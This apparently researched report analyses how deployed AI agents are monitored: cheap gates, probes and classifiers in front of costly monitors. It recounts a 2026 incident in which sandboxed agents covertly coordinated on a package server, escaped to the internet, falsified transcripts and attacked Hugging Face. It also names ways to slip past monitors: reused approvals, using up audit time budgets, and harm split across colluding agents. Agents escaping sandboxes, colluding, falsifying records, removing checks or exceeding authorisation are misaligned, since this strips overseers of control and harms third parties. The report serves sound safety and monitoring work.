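Old approvals can also become wrong. In one test by Hu and colleagues, an attacker used approvals from a first task to get harmful operations through in a second one. The system deleted the old approvals when the task changed, as intended, but its summary of the new task still mentioned the old one, so the GPT-4-Turbo auditor approved the operations again. Claude models resisted this attack. In the clinics' conversation, the negotiator repeats the same claim for 12 more rounds. If the monitor approved message 38 and the system reused that verdict, the system would not check the claim again, even after new evidence arrived.

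Hu and colleagues also limited the total auditing time for each program to 110 seconds, because long waits make tools fail. A program that exceeds the limit continues without live checks, although the system keeps its log. An attacker could use up the time on harmless operations that need an audit, then run a harmful one without a live check. An operator with a hard limit would do better to reserve some of the time for auditing irreversible actions, or to pause the program when the time runs out.

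### Classifiers and probes as gates

A gate can also be a small trained classifier. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Viola and Jones used this idea in 2001 to find objects in images, with a fast first layer that rejected most negative examples. The best measurements for language models come from Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give forbidden answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions. People tried to break each one by getting answers to questions about weapons of mass destruction.

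| Version | Compute (first version = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious gaps found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier calls a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe on the model's activations calls a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

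The third version used 5.4 times less compute than the second, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient large classifier, so the gate itself contributed less than a factor of 2. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one on the same text. Because it read all the traffic and passed only about 10 percent to the large one, it accounted for 77 percent of the total compute.

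A probe avoids most of this computation by reusing the guarded model's activations. In the last version, it sent 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier. This version has the overhead of about 1 percent mentioned earlier, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The probe's errors also resembled the large classifier's less than the small classifier's errors did, so its score was useful as a second opinion. The final decision gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier.

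The evidence on compute use is strong because it includes a month of real traffic. The evidence that the version using the least compute is also the hardest to break is weaker, because it rests on finding 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious vulnerabilities in the four versions. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but could easily have found three by chance.

Probes in other experiments did less well at low false-alarm rates. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, whether or not anyone was misbehaving. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their best probe found 43 percent of these conversations and the best language model found 55 percent. The probe needed about a millionth of the compute of the language models it matched in quality. Combining a probe with a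 language model gave better results than using either alone with the same compute.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, treating these as the cases on which the probe was least certain. This worked in their tests because half the conversations were high-stakes. If only one conversation in 100 is bad, the median conversation is clearly harmless, and this method would send the language model others like it. An operator should instead choose conversations with scores near the threshold at which the probe would raise an alarm.

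In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put a weak classifier in front of a large one to filter out prompts it was confident were harmless. The combination used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of accuracy. It was sometimes slightly better, because the weak classifier filtered out harmless prompts that the large one would have flagged. However, they warn that attackers could bypass the large classifier by making the weak one confident that a harmful prompt is harmless. They had not tested the combination against people trying to do this.

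Probes are also fast enough to run continuously. In tests on agent runs in *MCAIR* (2026), scoring a probe took less than 0.2 milliseconds, while a call to a language-model judge took one to three seconds. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 tiny classifiers at once on one model's internal features, and the model kept 97 to 98 percent of its normal speed. The classifiers' average accuracy was 80.5 percent, which is too low for an alarm but may be enough for a gate. But an operator couldn't call the monitor whenever any of the 1,000 fires, because at that accuracy at least one would probably fire on almost every message.

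### When a gate saves almost nothing

All these savings require a gate that costs much less than the monitor. By the formula in the theory section, a gate that costs a fifth as much as the monitor must keep a fifth of the traffic away from it to break even. The two costs were closer in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), where a small model screened requests for a language model that cost only $72 per million requests. Including the small model's tokens, the total cost fell by only 4.3 percent, and with one setting it rose by 4.7 percent. The main benefit was speed, because the gate released 34 to 41 percent of requests in about 0.3 seconds.

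In groups of agents, repeated checks can reduce the saving further. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses a gate to find faulty work in multi-agent workflows, and the gate checks the work again after an agent revises it. A false alarm can therefore lead to a review, a revision and another check.

Simple rules are fast enough to apply to every message between agents. Gosmar and Dahl cite a measurement in which passing a message between agents took about 7 milliseconds, or 0.11 percent of the total running time, while the models took nearly all of it. But rules that fire at the wrong time are a poor way to decide when to call a costly monitor. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested 847 pattern rules on coding agents. The rules flagged 86 percent of the bad runs, but the first flag came at the first bad step or within three steps after it in only 23 percent of those flagged runs.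 Random timing would have achieved 24 percent. Most of the flags came earlier, on harmless code.

If such a rule calls a monitor, the monitor may correctly approve the harmless step and never receive the bad one. An operator testing a gate should therefore count how often it selects the bad action itself, because counting flagged runs would make these rules look much better than they are.

### Harm that passes the gate in pieces

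Almost all of this evidence comes from single agents or from chats between a person and a model. The exceptions are *Jev-LiteMAS*, which deals with errors, and two small simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Some rules that work for one agent would probably fail in a group. For instance, one of Zhang and colleagues' sequence rules flags a colleague's request followed by a destructive operation. In a group where every task starts with a colleague's request, this rule would flag every deletion, and much of the compute saving could disappear.

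The greater danger is harm divided among messages that each look harmless, like the split security hole in ORBIT. A gate makes such harm harder to detect. If it forwards 10 percent of harmless-looking messages, choosing each independently, the monitor receives both halves of a harm split across two messages only 1 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' sequence rules don't solve this if the two halves are in different agents' logs. The rules also count suspicious verdicts separately for each agent, so two colluding agents could each receive two without raising an alarm.

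Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that fragments of a forbidden request, hidden in a long prompt, often became recognisable in a chat once the model started to answer. Agents, however, can leave the fragments in different files or send them to different tools, so the complete plan may never appear in any single message.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a user splits a harmful task into several innocent requests to one agent. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.95. But all 17 monitor configurations had trouble timing their first alarm to fall between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. An ordinary test would therefore count many alarms as detections even though they came too early to be justified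 or too late to help.

Pramod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the agent; showing monitors more of the history wasn't enough. A gate could do something similar by adding up weak scores from all agents that work on the same file or order, and calling the monitor when the total is high enough. The monitor should then read the connected messages together. Giving it more text adds a risk, however, because an agent's reasoning and tool output help a judge but also give a misaligned agent or an outside attacker a way to mislead it (*ScopeJudge*, 2026).

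The random sample described in the theory section doesn't reveal these misses if the monitor reads each sampled message alone, because each message looks harmless on its own. The operator has to sample whole conversations. Reading 1 percent of 10,000 conversations in full would take 1.5 million tokens, a hundredth of what a per-message monitor uses to read them all. But if one conversation in 100 were bad, the sample would contain only about one bad conversation, so the operator would need many samples to estimate how much the gate misses.

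## What monitoring of deployed agents has shown

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents held a conversation that OpenAI had not planned and that none of its misalignment monitors read. The conversation led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators later recovered the messages, which show in unusual detail what a monitor could have caught and when.

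### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with each other or the internet. But they all installed software packages through the same server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents left messages on this server for other agents to find.

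The first board began during training runs in the spring. The technical report that OpenAI published on the same day describes an agent that needed a file it could not reach and left a note on May 12 asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By May 26, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. In late June they took control of the package server, and on July 4 their activity crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which deleted the board, and resumed its security tests on July 7.

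A day later, an agent with an impossible task started a new board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. They investigated for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with help from the safety group Redwood Research. Over 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board.

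Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about unusual use of credentials, and the company connected it to the breach the next day. The alert came 11 days after the first message on the new board and eight days after the attack began.

### What the messages would have shown

The note of May 12 was a polite request for a file, and a per-message monitor looking for threats or lies would probably have passed it. But these agents were not supposed to be able to exchange messages, so the note was a warning sign regardless of its content. Ordinary code could have raised an alarm whenever an agent left text where other isolated agents could read it. The July board would have been harder to catch this way, because agents needed only permission to install packages to write on it.

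By July, the content was much easier to recognise. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by subject and hour. On the first evening, many were questions and requests for help. By July 10, most were about ways to trick the program that scored the test. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60 percent concerned the attack on Hugging Face, so a monitor that read five messages at random would have had a 99 percent chance of reading at least one about it. Even a tiny inspection budget would have been enough to find the attack if OpenAI had spent it on this traffic.

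The agents' written reasoning was even clearer. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal. Others called the attack unethical and left the board. One stopped because of its doubts, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A monitor would need both that message and the agent's reasoning to understand why it resumed, but both would be in that agent's history.

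Some agents were also much more important to monitor than others. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Following the links between messages would have given good reason to inspect that agent first.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications, in which the command that ran differed from the one recorded, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Both findings can be true if the log recorded the command correctly and the computer then ran a different one. In that case, a monitor needs a second record that the agent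 can't influence, such as a log of network traffic.

### Why nobody stopped it earlier

Two kinds of protection were missing from these tests. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop its public models from doing dangerous security work, because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI also used monitors that read agents' reasoning in many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work, but had not extended them to these evaluations. Anderson writes that OpenAI disabled monitoring intentionally. Unlike the classifiers, a monitor that read the transcripts and alerted staff would not have interfered with measuring the agents' abilities.

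However, people at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem three times before the second board existed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The leaders of that response still did not know about the board or what the communication meant.

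The June alert came one day after the agents had taken over the server and two weeks before the attack. It was a success by the usual measure of detection delay, but it prevented nothing because nobody acted on it in time.

The incident is also a poor guide to how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

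Agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the longer they worked. An operator who can inspect only a few runs could use both facts to choose which ones, because tasks that every earlier agent has failed and unusually long runs are easy to find without a language model.

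### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the system the company now uses to monitor its own agents. The system has four automatic layers followed by a human response. The early layers use little compute, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

| Layer | What it examines | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activations | All monitored traffic except frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use |
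| 1: reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | A flag from a probe, a random 5 percent of what the probes pass, or traffic that skips the probes |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task | A flag from the reviewing model |
| 3: automated investigation | The transcript compared with network logs and other records | A case from a sensitive workload, before the system decides whether to alert a person |

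The reviewing model directly checks traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking* attributes this exception to the sensitivity of the probes. Because this traffic skips the probes, a weak probe can't keep any of it from being reviewed, but OpenAI has to pay for many more reviews.

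OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology site, the company is still assessing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore adds the random 5 percent, which can catch at most about one in 20 of the cases that the probes miss but lets OpenAI estimate how many they miss.

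The random sample also sets a minimum on how much traffic the reviewing model must read. If the probes flagged 1 percent of traffic, the reviewing model would receive just under 6 percent in total, with five sixths of that coming from the sample, so making the probes more selective would save very little compute. If the probes flagged 20 percent, the sample would account for only a sixth of the reviews, and more selective probes could save much more.

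The reviewing model gets the context that the agent had when it acted, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. In frontier training and internal Codex use, it runs at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. Checking at the summary stage is sensible because a summary may leave out the evidence. Since a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. The agent does not wait for the verdict, so the review can limit harm but can't prevent the first bad action.

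SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents had access to the full conversation history. In the new system, mainly the investigating agent uses the full history. It can reconstruct events across several context windows (the text an agent can read at one time) and run code in isolation to test what happened. One version, the security investigator, looks for incidents that somebody has to stop, such as an escape from a sandbox. The other, the alignment investigator, looks for behaviour that researchers should study. This separation probably spares the security team many alerts about odd but harmless behaviour.

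The network logs used in layer 3 give the system evidence from outside the transcript. If an agent falsified its record of a command, as some did in July, the connection it opened could still appear in the network log. But layer 3 examines only cases that an earlier layer has passed on, so it can't correct a mistake by the reviewing model.

The reviewing model and the investigating agent both start from one agent's record. That would have worked in July, when single transcripts described the attack openly, but it is a weakness when several agents each do part of the harm. Anderson describes a 2025 case in which a hacking group used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the campaign from the pieces, much as ORBIT's per-message monitor failed against the colluding pair. Anderson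 knows of no current monitoring protocol that judges several agents' records together.

At the end of October, OpenAI's monitoring covered every reinforcement learning training run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It also covered all internal Codex traffic and most work with somewhat weaker models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, adds that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Coverage means that some automatic layer checks the traffic, but an alarm doesn't always reach a person immediately.

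### The replay and the September case

OpenAI tested its current monitors by replaying the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

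OpenAI ran this replay itself, on an incident it already knew about, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI wrote in August that, for its review of old transcripts, it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the monitors in the replay had the same improvements, the result is closer to a test on training data than to a forecast of how they would handle the next incident.

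The 30-minute figure also depends on which event the delay is measured from. The first message on the second board was posted on the evening of July 8, and the attack took place on July 11. If the warning came not much more than 30 hours before the attack, it came one to two days after the agents had begun an unauthorised conversation. That delay is more relevant to an operator who wants to stop the conversation before it leads to an escape.

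A replay of recorded behaviour also can't show what the staff would have done. They had already had two weeks to respond to the June alert. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They can no longer let a suspicious run continue during a long investigation, and this change may matter more than a faster monitor.

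The better evidence comes from a real case on September 20, when a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The response worked even though OpenAI had built the monitors before this behaviour had occurred.

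This is still a single case, and it involved one model reaching the internet rather than a group of agents misleading each other. An escape also leaves traces outside the conversation. The clinics' negotiator would be a harder test because its lie involves no forbidden connection.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic reviews its internal agents after they have finished. Diario TI (2026) compares the three companies and summarises the risk report that Anthropic published in August, with data up to July 15. Automated monitors, which run on weaker models than the ones they check, read transcripts of internal use. A separate monitor searches training data for cases in which a model cheated to get a reward. Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor. Doing so might teach them to hide the cheating.

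The company says most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors can read it, but publishes no percentage. For part of the traffic, it reviews only a 0.2 percent sample. That part included the security evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems earlier in the year.

If the rate applies to whole transcripts, an incident confined to one transcript has a one in 500 chance of being sampled. If an incident involves 1,200 agents on a message board, the chance of sampling at least one of their transcripts is 91 percent. Light sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that many agents are misbehaving, but very weak protection against a rare and serious action by one agent.

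Review after the fact can also be slow. On July 18, a Claude model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The company disclosed the case in October along with other unintended actions, and has cut live internet access in all its internal evaluations, a measure that doesn't depend on timely detection.

In another finding about Anthropic's monitoring, METR reported that during an incident with the model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. The reasoning contained a justification for the actions, and the monitor apparently accepted it. OpenAI's approach may have the same weakness, since its reviewing model also reads the reasoning. An operator could check important actions twice, once with the reasoning and once without,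 but this would take twice as many calls.

Google DeepMind published a roadmap for controlling its agents on June 18. According to Diario TI, the roadmap treats the agents as possible insider threats, like employees who might abuse their access, and bases its list of dangers on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The roadmap proposes three measures of monitoring: coverage, the ability to detect, and response time.

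These measures work best together. Gaps in coverage limit detection just as a gate's misses do, and they matter more if an agent can tell which traffic is not monitored. Detecting a case helps only if the response comes before the damage.

DeepMind reports that a prototype monitor reviewed about one million of its coding agents' tasks after they had run. The company used this experience to build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark. Most flagged events came from misunderstandings or agents too eager to complete their task, rather than from hostile intent.

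OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example of the same kind. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. An operator would want an alarm here because part of the protection was off, even though the agent had made an honest mistake and wasn't misaligned. But if such cases make up most of the alarms, the number of alarms is a poor measure of how often agents deceive or collude.

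Outside reviewers have found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the gaps found in its own. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

### Response times

The known cases differ enormously in how long it took the company to notice and respond.

| Event | First noticed | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents start the first message board, May 12 | By an internal team, late May | About two weeks | Leaders of the July response were unaware of the board |
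| Agents take over the package server, June 26 | Security alert, June 27 | One day | Staff investigated and let the run continue |
| Agents start the second board, July 8 | Security alert, July 19 | 11 days | OpenAI began to stop the evaluations |
| Model in training reaches the internet, September 20 | Misalignment monitors | 15 minutes | Human review after three more minutes, then a pause in training |
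| Claude model sends a false report to police, July 18 | By Anthropic, September 28 | 72 days | Disclosure, and no live internet access in internal evaluations |

The September case was the only one of these that a misalignment monitor caught while the agent was still running. The companies chose which cases to describe, and the events left different kinds of traces, so these cases don't establish that monitors are a thousand times faster than other methods.

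Stopping the agents can also take much longer than noticing them. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the models involved in the July 19 alert. It then found another copy of a model from the same family and shut that down on July 29, ten days after the alert. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, the company has since built a control room that can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order.

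OpenAI could end a serious incident in about an hour, with 30 minutes between checks, 30 minutes for a person to decide and 35 seconds to stop the model. This assumes that the first check catches the incident, the automatic investigation takes almost no time and someone answers the page immediately. Diario TI reports that outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach people only during working hours, and that the company has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic. An alert sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday would go unread for 63 hours if staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday, twice the warning time in the replay. September 20 was a Sunday, so the quick response depended on someone being available that weekend.

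### Costs and alarms

According to Diario TI, false alarms are one reason OpenAI limits its alerts. This suggests that staff attention is the tightest limit on monitoring at a company with more compute than almost any other operator. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the problem to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Important signals get lost among the rest, and 71 percent of analysts report burnout.

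The clearest published figure for compute is still the overhead of about 1 percent for Anthropic's classifiers, which perform a narrower task than detecting collusion among agents. OpenAI wrote in August that it was putting significantly more compute into monitors that read agents' reasoning, but didn't say how much. Srikumar and Nguyen write that a bank would find it impractical to store and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and message between agents, so they recommend detailed logs only where the stakes are high.

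Investigations are also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model calls to examine the Hugging Face messages and some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript if the transcripts accounted for all of it. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Even at ten seconds each, reading 70,000 messages and files would take a person 194 hours, and the transcripts were far longer.

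Diario TI's comparison doesn't give the number of alerts, the false-alarm rate or the cost of monitoring for any of the three companies. An operator who wanted to copy one of these systems would need all three figures. The statement that most flags had innocent causes doesn't show how many flags people had to check. If DeepMind's prototype had flagged 1 percent of its million tasks, people would have had 10,000 flags to check, which would take 833 hours at five minutes each. At 0.1 percent, two people could do the work in about a week.

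### The cases nobody finds

We know only about the incidents that somebody found, so even the September case doesn't show what fraction of incidents are detected. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control. Even if a court accepted all 80, the true number could be higher.

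Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the number of alarms halves after a new model arrives, its agents may be behaving better, the monitors may be worse at recognising its misconduct, or people may be giving it safer tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that changing users and tasks make models difficult to compare. It also warns that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that what it observes among its own researchers may not apply to other users.

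A monitoring system may have no known disasters only because the models it monitors can't yet do much harm. Diario TI reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and judged the risk to be low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. If METR is right, a year without disasters with today's models would be little evidence of how well the same monitors would work on stronger ones.

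Reading the agents' reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI says that models such as Astra have gained some control over what their reasoning reveals, and DeepMind expects that reading it will no longer be enough if models learn to hide their intentions. The July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor that would have caught them could still miss an agent that keeps its plans out of the text, and no alarm would show that the monitor's detection rate had fallen.

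OpenAI says it evaluates its monitoring by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors. Tests on recorded and simulated cases provide a detection rate, but only for misconduct that someone has already seen or imagined. Red-teaming can reveal a monitor's weaknesses, but not how often agents would exploit them.

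An audit of ordinary traffic comes closest to providing the missing number, if the auditors also read conversations that no monitor flagged. They would have to read many of them, because even if they read 1,000 at random and found nothing wrong, up to about 0.3 percent of the traffic could still be bad, or 3,000 tasks in a million.

OpenAI also uses AI agents to provoke rare failures. These agents change a model's task and surroundings, observe what it does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would have caught these failures. This gives a detection rate for failures too rare to appear in normal traffic, but how often they occur unprovoked remains unknown.

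More outside evidence should follow. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, and METR is due to assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has promised access to its monitoring systems, training data and source code. In METR's earlier reviews, both OpenAI and Anthropic could remove confidential details before publication, so the published reports may omit the rates an operator would most like to copy.
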